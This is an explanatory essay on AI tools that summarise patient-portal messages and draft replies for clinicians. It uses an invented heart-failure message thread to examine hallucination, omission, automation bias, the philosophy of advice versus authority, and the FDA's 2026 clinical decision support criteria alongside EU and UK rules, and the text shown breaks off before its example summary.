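# AI as an Advisory Tool in Clinical Care: Message Summaries, Clinician Review and Responsibility

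## Care by message and the argument for AI that only advises

In distributed care, several people look after one patient from different places and at different times, coordinating through messages and shared records. This is now a common way to care for people with long-term illness. Someone who goes home from hospital with heart failure, a condition in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid collects in the body, may depend on a specialist clinic, a general practice, a community nurse and a relative, and these people may never meet. Since about 2023, hospitals and practices have been adding AI tools that summarise and sort the messages, draft replies and sometimes suggest a diagnosis or treatment. These tools are usually understood to advise clinicians, who make the decisions.

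### Who writes to whom

In many health systems, patients and clinicians communicate mainly through the patient portal, a secure website linked to the electronic health record. Patients can use it to read much of their record, request prescriptions and write to the care team. *From Internet to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Bots* explains that they can also share their access with a caregiver, who can then read and write on their behalf. Many patients use the portal to send home blood pressure readings or report how they are responding to a medicine. Some portals separate messages by purpose. *Barriers and Enablers to Asynchronous Secure Messaging Use* describes an Ontario hospital where patients use one route for appointments and another for medical questions. In England, patients of general practices fill in online consultation forms for much the same purposes.

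Clinicians also write to one another, often through channels that don't connect well. RCP (2026), a policy paper from the UK's Royal College of Physicians, reports that most National Health Service (NHS) patients have data in more than one electronic record, even within a single organisation, and that information passes poorly between primary care and hospitals.

Families and clinicians fall back on ordinary messaging apps where formal systems are unavailable. *UDLCO CRH* (2026), a draft book chapter posted on a blog, describes a 62-year-old man who becomes dizzy at home after treatment for a heart condition. His relatives and a few clinicians exchange more than 40 messages in 24 hours. Nobody states when the dizziness began or which medicines had changed, and clinicians ask for details that are already in the thread. The chapter calls the case synthetic, though based on real ones, so it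 illustrates the problem without measuring it.

### An invented example: twelve messages in five days

In another invented case, a 78-year-old woman is at home after a hospital stay for heart failure. Over five days she, her daughter, a community nurse, her general practice and the hospital's heart failure clinic exchange twelve messages.

On the first day the clinic tells the practice and the nurse that the patient is home and should weigh herself every morning (message 1). The practice books a review for the following week (2), and the daughter asks which day the nurse will visit (3). On the second day the daughter reports that her mother has gained 3 kg "on our old scales" (4), and the practice passes this on to the clinic (5). On the third day the clinic asks the nurse to take a blood sample (6) and doubles the patient's dose of diuretic, a drug that makes the kidneys pass more fluid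 (7). The daughter confirms that her mother has started the new dose (8). On the fourth day the nurse writes that the potassium result is pending (9), and the practice moves the review to later in the day (10). On the fifth day the patient writes that she is breathless at night and thinks it is nerves (11). Her daughter asks whether the pharmacy has the repeat prescription ready (12).

Messages 4, 7, 9 and 11 matter most clinically. Rapid weight gain after a hospital stay for heart failure often means that fluid is building up again, but the hospital weighed her on different scales, which may account for part of the 3 kg. Diuretics can change the level of potassium in the blood, and a level that is too low or too high can disturb the heart's rhythm, so the pending result matters more now that the dose has doubled. Breathlessness at night is a common sign of worsening heart failure, even if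 the patient attributes it to something else.

Everything in the thread is routine. A clinician quoted in Michigan Medicine's *Medicare pays for message-based e-visits. Are older adults using them?* says that adjusting doses based on a patient's own log of blood pressure or blood sugar does not necessarily require a visit. All twelve messages in the example are in one shared record, which makes them easier to follow than in many real systems.

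### Why reading the messages has become a burden

A thread of twelve messages takes a few minutes to read, but a clinician has many such threads open at once, and the number is growing.

The largest count comes from researchers at NYU Langone Health in New York. According to NYU Langone Health's *Digital health tools are reshaping healthcare*, they examined more than 8 billion interactions between January 2020 and December 2025 at US hospitals and clinics that use records made by Epic, the country's largest vendor. AJMC's *Patient Portal Messages Outpace Office Visits* (2026) reports the rates. Messages from patients rose from 0.99 to 2.50 a year per active patient over the period. Office visits rose by 17% and telephone calls fell by only 6%, so the messages added to the existing work. Messaging was uneven across patients, and only 30% of active patients sent any message in the first quarter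 of 2025. Clinicians and staff wrote 3.25 billion messages and patients wrote 1.34 billion, so much of the text in a long thread is likely to be the care team's own.

Online requests to general practices in England have also grown. NHS England's *Millions more online consultation submissions by patients to practices in September* (2025) reports that practices received 4.4 million in September 2024 and 6.5 million a year later. From 1 October 2025 every practice had to keep its online form open throughout working hours. By May 2026 the monthly total was 8.0 million, of which 5.5 million were clinical, according to NHS England's *Submissions via Online Consultation Systems in General Practice, May 2026* (2026). That is about one request for every eight registered patients, and it is an undercount because several software suppliers sent only partial data. Some of the growth after October must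 reflect the new rule, but the increase between September 2024 and September 2025 came before it. The telephone remains the larger channel, with 31 million calls to practices in October 2025, according to Pulse Today.

The change extends beyond rich English-speaking systems. *Contacts with Patients in Croatian Family Medicine Practices* found that daily contacts per practice rose from 26.0 in 2019 to 70.5 in 2025, while the median annual number of email consultations rose from 42 to 3,669.

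For the individual doctor, these messages amount to a second caseload. University of Michigan's *Study finds family medicine physicians receive highest number of electronic in-basket messages* reports that 295 primary care physicians received almost 2.2 million inbox messages in 2023, or about twenty each a day, weekends included. Doctors answer some of them in the evening. The American Medical Association's *Phone calls stable, patient portal messages keep piling* reports that the time primary care physicians spent in the medical record outside working hours rose from 10.6 to 11.3 hours a week between 2019 and 2022. That increase is modest, and messages may not account for all of it.

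Besides being numerous, the messages arrive unsorted. AJMC cites earlier research in which more than 30% of patient messages concerned administration, and these arrive alongside questions that need a medical decision. *How patient portal message volume drives physician burnout* (2026), an opinion piece on KevinMD, gives a plausible explanation. A patient with a question after hours used to either call the office and reach the doctor on call or wait until the next working day, and that choice separated urgent matters from routine ones. On a portal, both go to the same inbox at any hour. In the invented thread, the patient mentions breathlessness between a changed appointment and a question about the pharmacy.

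### How many clinicians use AI for this work

Vendors and hospitals have offered AI as a remedy, and clinicians have adopted it quickly, though less for messages than for other paperwork. In the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of US physicians reported using AI to summarise charts, up from 12% in 2024, and 19% reported using it to draft replies to portal messages, up from 9%.

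Adoption rates are higher when counted by institution. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) reports that 36% of health systems use AI to draft replies to patients, based on a market research firm's poll of executives at 120 US systems. The figure deserves some caution because the sample is small and the firm sells advice to the industry. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* describes a broader survey of 2,174 US hospitals, 31.5% of which had generative AI built into the health record in 2024.

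Healthcare professionals who have the tool also don't always use its drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the audit logs of 75 healthcare professionals at a New York City health system and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. The software had drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered.

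In the UK, the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) surveyed 2,108 general practitioners in 2025. The Nuffield Trust's *AI* reports that 28% use AI in clinical practice, but only 13% use tools that their practice supplies. RCGP's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists documentation and note-taking as the most common uses. Among hospital doctors, the Royal College of Physicians found that 16% use AI every day and another 15% every week.

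### How a language model produces a summary or a draft

Most of these tools use a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to produce text. The process has three steps.

First, ordinary software combines the messages, parts of the patient's record and a written instruction, called a prompt, which might ask for a five-line summary for a heart failure nurse. Next, the model calculates which word or fragment of a word is likely to follow, given this input and what it has written so far. It adds one fragment and repeats the calculation until the text is complete. The likelihoods come from patterns in the text its developers trained it on. Finally, the software shows the result to the clinician. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (Lee, 2025) examines a drafting tool at an Ohio medical centre that let clinicians use, edit or ignore the draft.

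The model produces likely next words rather than looking up facts, and unless developers add a separate check, nothing compares the finished sentences with the record. The model also works only from what the software passes to it. In the pilot that Lee describes, which ran in 2023 and 2024 on a model now long out of date, the hospital limited the input for reasons of privacy, cost and speed. For a general medical message, the model received the patient's name, pharmacy, age, allergies and future appointments. It received the medication list and recent test results only for messages that the system had classed as clerical. Under those settings, a model drafting a reply to the daughter's report of weight gain might have had no indication that her mother was taking a diuretic.

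A hallucination is a statement in an AI output that its source material does not support. *Using generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Scott, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) defines the word a little differently, as plausible but factually incorrect information. For a tool that works from a record, it is better to judge statements against the source. Suppose a summary of the invented thread, written on the fourth day, gives the potassium as normal, and the laboratory reports a normal value on the sixth. The statement is still a hallucination, because nobody knew the value when the model wrote it.

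An omission is a clinically relevant fact that is in the source material but missing from the output. Every summary leaves things out, and a cardiologist doesn't need the question about the pharmacy. But if a summary gives the weight gain as 3 kg and drops "on our old scales", it makes the figure seem more certain than the daughter did, even though it contains no false statement.

Automation bias, by contrast, is a human error. It is the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, either by following its wrong advice or by failing to act when it gives no warning. A doctor makes the first mistake by reading that the potassium is normal and no longer waiting for the result, and the second by never opening message 11 because breathlessness is missing from the summary.

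### The four-premise argument

Nobody in this field seriously claims that the tools are free of such errors. The case for using them anyway depends on the clinician. RCP says that AI must "support – not replace – clinical judgement". The chapter in *UDLCO CRH* calls AI "non-authoritative" support and reserves decisions for clinicians. Tim Burdick, a family doctor who co-wrote a large study of AI drafts, says in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* that he does not foresee portals replying to patients without a clinician editing the text first. The reasoning behind these positions has four premises and a two-part conclusion.

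1. The tool advises and the clinician decides.
2. What the tool hands over is a sound enough basis for the decision.
3. The clinician can catch, and does catch, the errors that matter.
4. Whoever can check the advice and makes the decision is rightly answerable for it.

Therefore clinicians can use the tool without trusting it as an authority, and responsibility stays with the clinician.

Premise 1 is about roles. An advisory, or non-authoritative, tool gives the clinician output to weigh, but does not settle or replace the clinician's decision. The premise covers message summaries and clinical decision support in general, meaning software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a patient's care (US law has its own test for which of this software counts as a medical device). In the thread, a tool might propose a higher dose of diuretic, but the prescriber at the clinic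 decides whether to change it.

Premise 2 is about the material a decision is based on. A prescriber who reads a summary instead of the twelve messages bases the decision on whatever the summary contains. "Sound enough" allows some imperfection, and how much depends on the decision. A receptionist rebooking the review needs very little from the thread, while the person doubling the diuretic needs to know about the scales.

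Premise 3 contains two claims: that the clinician can catch errors in the summary, and that the clinician does catch them. The first requires access to the original messages, time to read them and the knowledge to see what is wrong. The second is about behaviour, which experiments on automation bias can test. Together they amount to independent review, in which the clinician checks the output against its sources and their own judgement before acting on it. Premises 2 and 3 can compensate for each other. A defender of the argument can admit that summaries are often faulty if review is dependable, or that review is patchy if the faults are rare and minor.

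Premise 4 is a principle about responsibility, meaning which person or body must answer for a decision, morally or professionally. Liability, the legal duty to compensate for harm, is separate and may fall on someone else. The principle ties responsibility to control, which the prescriber had because they chose the dose and could have opened message 4.

The two halves of the conclusion depend on different premises. The claim that clinicians can safely use the tool without treating it as an authority follows, if at all, from the first three. The claim that responsibility stays with the clinician depends on premise 4 and on the clinician deciding and being able to check, but not on the clinician actually checking. Under this argument, a prescriber who could have read the whole thread but never opened it would still be responsible, even though the patient would have lost the protection that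 the review was supposed to give her.

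## What makes a tool advisory rather than authoritative

The argument's first premise, that the tool advises and the clinician decides, depends on a distinction between advice and authority that people often leave vague. Suppose the prescriber at the heart failure clinic asks a colleague about the patient's 3 kg weight gain, and he says he would double the diuretic. That gives her one more reason to double it, which she weighs with everything else she knows, such as the old scales and the blood test not yet taken. Now suppose the clinic also has a protocol against raising a diuretic dose without a recent potassium result. A prescriber who accepts the protocol doesn't weigh it against the weight gain. She waits for the result, even if she would have judged this case differently.

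### Adding a reason and replacing reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of this difference. Most reasons for acting are first-order. The weight gain is a reason to raise the dose, and the missing blood test is a reason to wait. Raz argued that there are also second-order reasons, which are about how to treat the first-order ones. One kind, the exclusionary reason, is a reason not to act on certain first-order reasons. It takes them out of consideration, however strong they are, rather than outweighing them. On this account, an authority's directive, such as the protocol, is a reason to do as directed and also excludes at least some of the reasons against doing so. Advice, such as the colleague's opinion, is one more first-order reason.

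Raz also proposed a way to justify authority, the normal justification thesis, which Darwall (2011) sets out and rejects in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*. According to the thesis, one person normally has authority over another if the second would comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by treating the first person's directives as authoritative. The potassium protocol passes this test if prescribers who follow it make better decisions than those who judge each case afresh. Darwall objects that these are the wrong kind of reasons, because following someone's directives may be wise even if that person has no right to issue them. Similarly, a dosing program could be so accurate that a clinician would do best by always following it, but a clinician who ignored it would not wrong the program.

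Philosophers also disagree about exclusionary reasons themselves. Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, argues that nobody ever needs them to deliberate well. Moore, in *Requiem for a Concept*, lists the many things Raz hoped to explain with them, including the deference people owe to advice from an expert in the subject. That example makes advice harder to distinguish from authority, because advice from a good enough adviser starts to work like a directive.

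For clinical software, a more modest version of the distinction is enough, one that doesn't depend on who is right about exclusionary reasons. A tool's output is advisory for a clinician if she goes on considering the other reasons and would act against the output if those reasons were strong enough. It is authoritative if she stops considering them once she has the output.

A summary of messages rarely contains instructions, so authority over belief matters here as well as authority over action. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski modelled her account of epistemic authority, or authority over belief, on Raz's account. On her account, an epistemic authority's belief gives other people a reason to believe the same thing, and that reason replaces their own reasons on the question. Clinicians already treat laboratories in much this way. If a prescriber guesses from the symptoms that a patient's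 potassium is low and the laboratory then reports a normal value, she drops her guess rather than averaging the two.

Whether an AI system can be an epistemic authority is a more recent dispute. The argument that it can is that if a system is right more often than its user on some question, and she has good grounds for thinking so, she will make fewer mistakes by deferring to it. The argument against is that Zagzebski's account concerns what an authority believes and how conscientiously they formed the belief, and it is doubtful that a language model has beliefs. In a clinic, the more pressing question is probably whether the user has good grounds for thinking the system is more reliable, because nobody can give an error rate for one summary of one message thread, as a laboratory can for its potassium test.

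Summaries also raise a problem that Raz's account doesn't cover. A prescriber who follows the potassium protocol knows which reasons she is setting aside. But if a summary doesn't mention the old scales, she never learns that the weight was in doubt, so she has fewer reasons to consider, even though the summary contains no directive.

### The end of the "Greek Oracle"

Designers of medical software faced this question decades before language models. In the 1970s, a group at the University of Pittsburgh built INTERNIST-1, a program for diagnosis across general internal medicine. *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference* (Miller, 2010), by one of the program's builders, describes how clinicians used it. A clinician translated the case into findings from the program's vocabulary of about 5,000, typed them in, and watched while the program worked towards a diagnosis. This usually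 took 60 to 90 minutes.

The program did impressively well on difficult published cases, but it could not represent the order in which symptoms appeared. In appendicitis, pain often begins around the navel and moves to the lower right of the abdomen within hours. A patient with Crohn's disease, a long-term inflammation of the bowel, might have had pain in the lower right for years and then developed it around the navel. According to Miller, the program would have distinguished the two patients only by labeling one's pain "acute" and the other's "chronic".

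Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, argued that few clinicians had adopted such programs partly because early developers had chosen too ambitious a model of what they were for. In the oracle model, the clinician hands over the whole case and waits for the answer. Miller later objected on practical grounds that clinicians rarely lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is hard, and that they need help with a part of the problem.

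The group's next program, Quick Medical Reference, was a set of tools that ran on office computers and gave results within seconds or a few minutes. A clinician could enter four findings (fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low proportion of red cells in the blood) and get a ranked list of 135 possible diagnoses. She could also propose her own diagnosis, and the program would list the findings that diagnosis explained, the expected findings that were absent, and what she might check next. *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* describes the redesign as a move to a more interactive, user-controlled approach.

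The critique function is a good model of advice because the clinician forms a view first, and the program then gives her reasons for and against it. She often uses a modern summary as she would have used the oracle, receiving finished text before she has formed any view of the case. Clinicians were put off INTERNIST-1 partly because it was slow. Modern summaries are as quick as Quick Medical Reference, so slowness no longer keeps clinicians from relying on an oracle.

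### Advisory by label, by design and by effect

"Advisory" can describe what a tool's maker claims, how the maker built it, or what clinicians do with it. A tool is advisory by label if its maker presents it as support for a clinician's judgement. It is advisory by design if it gives clinicians what they need to disagree with it, such as the sources, the alternatives and enough time. It is advisory by effect if clinicians who use it keep weighing reasons other than its output.

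A tool can be advisory in one of these senses but not another. Suppose a summary of the twelve messages is headed "for information only", and each line links to the message behind it. The summary is advisory by label and by design, but it isn't advisory by effect if the prescriber always acts on the summary alone.

Political philosophers draw a related distinction between a state's de facto authority and its right to rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a state has de facto authority if it keeps public order and people generally obey it because many of them believe it has that right. Software can likewise acquire de facto authority in a clinic without anyone deciding to give it any.

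Aiersilan (2026), in *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care*, argues that this is already happening. The choice of training data and the layout of the screen shape what a physician pays attention to, and on this view they act as medical regulation that no legislature passed. This is a position paper without new data, so it doesn't show how strong the influence is. It proposes a useful design in which patient data goes both to the AI system and directly to the physician, who never has to depend on the system's filtered version. In the thread, that would mean showing the prescriber the messages themselves along with the summary.

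### The FDA's four criteria

US law comes closest to turning this distinction into a working test. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA explains its current reading of the act in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January that replaced a 6 January version with only a small correction. Unlike the statute, the guidance is not binding.

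To escape regulation as a device, software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. **Inputs.** Its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
2. **Information.** Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind such as clinical guidelines.
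3. **Recommendations.** Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. **Independent review.** Its purpose includes letting the professional review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when she decides about an individual patient.

The potassium result shows how the criteria on inputs and information differ. Software that converts the electrical response of a blood sample into a potassium level is a device, but software that reads the finished value from the patient's record can fall outside regulation if it meets the other criteria.

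The FDA's criterion on recommendations is close to Raz's distinction. The agency accepts software that informs or influences a decision and rejects software that replaces or directs the professional's judgement. A list of options meets the criterion, even if the software ranks them, and so does a list of possible next steps, but a specific treatment directive does not. The agency's acceptable examples include summaries of patient data, such as discharge papers, and software that offers treatment options for heart failure based on the stage of the disease and clinical guidelines.

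### One recommendation instead of a list

Sometimes only one option makes sense, and a list of alternatives is unnecessary. The earlier edition of FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, from 2022, made no exception for such cases. The agency reasoned that a clinician who sees a single answer is more likely to accept it without looking at other information, so it considered software that gives only one answer a device.

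The 2026 edition is more lenient. A specific output still fails the criterion on recommendations, but the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. If the same software also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, the agency would regulate it.

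Law firms have described this change differently. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) states that software that gives a single recommendation can now fall outside the device definition. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), reading the text more closely in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, conclude that such software still fails the test and that the agency is choosing not to act. Developers get the same result for now, but the agency can withdraw its leniency later.

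Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency never defines "clinically appropriate". In the thread, a tool that proposed only "double the diuretic" after message 4 would have a weak claim to the exception, since the nurse could first have weighed the patient on reliable scales. A more basic problem is that the developer or the software must determine, before the clinician sees the output, that only one option is appropriate, and comparing the alternatives may have been the hardest part of the decision for that patient.

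The guidance does not make clear why the agency relaxed the rule. It dropped the 2022 passage on single answers, and its only citation on automation bias is still a 2004 conference paper about time-critical decision support. Cooley criticises that citation as too old to carry much weight. This criticism applies to the agency's caution about urgent decisions, but it does not support allowing single recommendations.

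### Decisions that can't wait

The criterion on independent review excludes time-critical decisions. A professional who must act at once is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for a recommendation, so software for a critical, time-sensitive task can't meet the criterion. The FDA adds that automation bias increases under urgency. Its examples of devices include software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis from patient information and sounds an alarm. The agency is willing to forgo regulating software that recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain, but not software that does so for acute back pain after an injury.

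The reasoning fits the account of advice given above. Someone with no time to consider other reasons can only follow the output or ignore it, so the output isn't serving as advice. But the agency has not specified when a decision becomes time-critical, and Covington notes that this question was already open in 2022. Cooley objects that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their careers.

The exclusion also does not cover time pressure that comes from a clinician's workload. The agency's examples tie urgency to the patient's condition, and for software that qualifies for the exclusion, they assume a professional with enough time and training to understand the basis of the advice. But a family doctor who receives about twenty inbox messages a day may have very little time for any of them, and so may rush a decision that is not urgent for the patient.

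### What independent review requires

The agency recommends that developers give the clinician four kinds of information, but developers may take another approach if it also allows independent review.

- The software or its labelling should state its purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for.
- It should identify the inputs, how to obtain them, why they are relevant and how good the data must be.
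- It should describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the method. This includes the data behind it and the results of clinical studies, so that a clinician can judge whether it suits her own patients.
- The output should show the relevant facts about the individual patient and what is unknown, including missing or unexpected data.

Two of the agency's examples show how software can fail on this criterion alone. One program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It is still a device, because the clinician can't see which inputs it used, how independent the test data was of the training data, or which variables drove the recommendation. Another program ranks treatments for depression by their results in clinical studies. It fails because the clinician can't read the full studies or see which ones best match her patient.

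The requirement to show what is unknown is the most useful one for the message thread. A tool that suggests options for the diuretic should display the weight gain together with the doubt about the scales, and list the potassium as pending. Under the guidance, recommendations should also rest on inputs that don't omit material information. A developer could meet much of this by linking each statement to the message it came from.

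A language model's method is harder to explain. A clinician can compare a recommendation with a published guideline, but a general description of the model's training does little to explain why a summary left out a particular message. The 2026 guidance gives developers limited help. It mentions AI and machine learning only once, as examples of methods a developer might describe, so Covington's description of it as silent on AI is nearly right. It is unclear how a clinical chatbot or an AI-written referral letter could satisfy the criterion.

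The main changes since 2022 are these:

| Matter | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | Fails the criterion on recommendations | Still fails, but the FDA won't enforce if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Risk score for a disease | Counts as a specific output, so the software is a device | The FDA removed this statement and gives several risk scores as examples of non-enforcement |
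| Time-critical use | Fails the criteria on recommendations and on independent review | The main discussion is now under independent review; several examples still cite both |
| Description of the method | A summary of the logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, at a level of detail suited to the user |
| Presentation | No specific advice on information overload | The most relevant information first, with further detail available |

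Gonzalez and Newberger welcome the lighter disclosure because the older demands were almost impossible to meet. They also ask whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety in some places, since a risk score without proper validation can harm patients. Both points seem right. A busy clinician might read a shorter explanation, but it also gives her less to check.

### Three hard cases from the thread

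Suppose the patient types her weight into a message every morning, and a tool reads the weights and lists follow-up options for the clinic. The FDA would probably accept this tool but would reject one that reads a continuous stream from a body sensor. The difference depends on what counts as a pattern, which the agency defines as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements of a signal. Although five morning weights might fit that definition literally, the agency adds that separate readings taken at intervals generally don't make a pattern. It accepts a tool that uses the average daily steps of a patient with chronic lung disease, but rejects tools that analyse hourly oxygen readings or glucose readings taken every 30 minutes.

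This has an odd result, because the sensor might remove the doubt about the scales and give the clinic better information. The rule still makes some sense, because a prescriber can review the tool's input herself when it is five typed numbers, but not when it is thousands of sensor readings. The agency acknowledges a continuum between single and continuous measurements, so a tool that uses readings every few hours would be hard to classify.

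Sending the same summary to both the clinic and the daughter creates another difficulty. Suppose it reports the weight gain and breathlessness and recommends that someone review the diuretic that day. If the summary goes to the clinic or the community nurse, the tool may be exempt from regulation, since the agency counts nurses as health care professionals. If it also goes to the daughter, the tool is a device, because the exemption does not cover software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers. Covington notes that the 2026 guidance contains no new policy on tools for the public, although the agency may choose not to enforce the rules against some of them under its other policies.

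The different treatment assumes that a professional can check the advice and a relative can't, but a professional licence is only a rough guide to who can review what. The assumption is reasonable for the breathlessness, which the patient herself took for nerves. It is less reasonable for the weight, because the daughter wrote the message about the old scales and would notice if the summary left them out.

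The last case concerns how far ahead a tool predicts. The agency is prepared not to regulate a tool that estimates the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, for planning before the operation. It would regulate a tool that predicted a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger observe that nobody can tell where the line falls between these periods. Cooley says the exclusion covers recommendations that need a response within 24 hours, but the agency's 24 hours refers to how far ahead the software predicts.

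A 90-day estimate for the patient in the thread may be easier to keep outside regulation than a 24-hour estimate, but for heart failure the longer period may not be enough. Another of the agency's examples is a tool for professionals who manage heart failure, which uses information such as daily heart rate, oxygen level and blood pressure to predict hospital admission for the condition. The agency classes it as a device because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports time-critical decisions, and the example mentions no prediction period. A 90-day estimate can also prompt a decision the same afternoon, especially if it arrives on the day that the patient reports breathlessness at night.

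### How Europe, the UK and Illinois draw the line

Informing a professional who then decides helps software escape regulation in the US, but in the European Union it puts the software in a regulated class. Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, medical device software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions belongs at least in class IIa, a middle risk class that requires assessment by an outside body. It goes into a higher class if the decisions could cause serious harm or death.

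That classification also generally brings AI software under the high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Article 26 requires organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties are not yet in force. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment moved them to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

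NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI scribes, which turn spoken consultations into notes, distinguished software that only transcribes from software that uses generative AI to summarise. Software that summarises probably counts as a medical device. The guidance concerned consultations, but a tool that condenses a message thread does similar work.

A 2025 Illinois law allows licensed therapists to use AI for administrative and supplementary support, such as preparing notes. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it produces. The law regulates what professionals do with AI, so it reflects the tool's actual effect more closely than a test based on the maker's purpose, although a therapist can still approve a plan without thinking about it.

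### Advisory in law, decisive in use

The four US criteria concern the software's label, design and purpose, so a developer can satisfy them all before any clinician has used it. The criterion on independent review requires that professionals be able to examine the basis for a recommendation, but not that they do so. The FDA comes closest to addressing how the software affects clinicians in practice when it notes that some developers may need to test whether their explanations are usable.

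This approach is defensible because a regulator has to be able to classify a product before it goes on sale. Developers control the claims they make and the screens they build, but not how a tired clinician behaves. If a product's legal status depended on how each clinic used it, the same software could be a device in one clinic and exempt in the next.

The FDA may be moving towards treating autonomy as a matter of degree. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which would set regulatory expectations by a tool's clinical significance and level of autonomy (Katten, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Autonomy ranges from purely informational outputs, such as a risk score, to systems that prescribe medicines themselves (Crowell & Moring, *FDA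 Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, 2026). The agency also asks whether systems that carry out several steps on their own need more oversight because people have fewer chances to review what they do (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The paper is not yet policy, or even draft guidance (Lenz, *Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026), and comments are open until 19 October 2026.

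Ranking tools by autonomy would still miss an important kind of influence. A summary that left out the old scales would rank low because it would take no action and recommend nothing. But it could determine the dose if the prescriber read nothing else, even though she signed the order herself.

The premise that the clinician decides therefore has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, a clinician makes the final choice and could have chosen otherwise. That is true of nearly every tool discussed so far, and the law can ensure it. On the strong reading, her own weighing of the reasons determines the choice, which a tool's legal status can't establish. The claim that clinicians can safely use the tool without trusting it as an authority depends on the strong reading, because a clinician's signature alone doesn't protect patients from a bad summary.

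To find out whether clinicians treat a tool's output as advice or as authority, a clinic could look at cases where the output was wrong and the messages contained enough information for a clinician to notice the error. A count of how often clinicians depart from the output across all cases would be hard to interpret, because clinicians who rarely depart from a very accurate tool may be weighing its output carefully and agreeing with it.

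## What a summary of messages can carry and what it loses

The argument's second premise is that the tool gives the clinician a sound enough basis for the decision. When the prescriber at the heart failure clinic reads a summary instead of the twelve messages, whether that premise holds depends on what the summary leaves out and how it words the rest.

A summary is a selection from a source, usually reworded, for a particular reader. Writing one is mostly deciding what to include. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) examined the notes from 5,000 hospital admissions, which averaged about 580 sentences each. A language model compared every sentence with the clinician's account of the stay in the discharge summary. By its count, the clinicians had stated 5.9% of the sentences directly, touched on another 30.5%, and left out the remaining 63.5%. These percentages are rough, because the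 model agreed only moderately with two clinicians who labelled a sample, but clinicians clearly discard most of what is in the notes.

Knowing what to leave out of a summary takes clinical judgement. The daughter's question about the repeat prescription (message 12) could matter because the clinic doubled the diuretic on the third day, so the tablets at home are running out twice as fast. If the patient has none left, that may be why she is breathless. Seeing this takes the rest of the thread and some knowledge of what the drug does. Without them, the question looks like the safest thing to drop.

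In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues (2026) interviewed Dutch general practitioners who had tried a tool that writes notes from a recorded consultation. One of them regarded summarising as part of clinical reasoning and thought that doctors who used the tool could lose that part of their reasoning.

### From extracting facts to recommending action

People use "summary" for at least four tasks, which differ in how much of the decision they leave to the clinician.

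An extraction tool copies stated facts out of the messages, such as "3 kg gain, daughter, day 2, old scales". Somebody has chosen in advance which facts to look for, but the prescriber still interprets them and can check each one against a single message. In *EPPC-CARE*, Fodeh, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026) did a version of this extraction, using six language models to label communication behaviours in secure messages between patients and providers.

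A tool that condenses twelve messages into a few sentences has to choose which facts the prescriber will consider and how to connect them. The summary "Weight up 3 kg despite doubled diuretic" takes both facts from the thread but implies the wrong order. The daughter reported the gain on the second day, and the clinic doubled the dose on the third. The word "despite" makes it look as if the treatment has failed, which might lead the prescriber to raise the dose again.

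A tool that interprets draws a conclusion from the facts, such as "fluid is building up again". The conclusion may well be right, but it answers a question the prescriber would otherwise have asked herself, which is how much of the weight gain is fluid and how much is error in the scales. A tool that recommends proposes an action, such as "see the patient today", and leaves her mainly to accept or reject it.

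The FDA is wary of software that directs treatment, which is sensible for a regulator, but the four jobs are hard to separate in practice. A clinic may ask a language model only to condense messages, but a single conjunction in the summary can amount to an interpretation.

### A flawed summary of the twelve messages

Suppose the patient's diuretic is furosemide, and that message 7 raised it from 40 mg to 80 mg a day. On the fifth day a tool gives the prescriber this summary:

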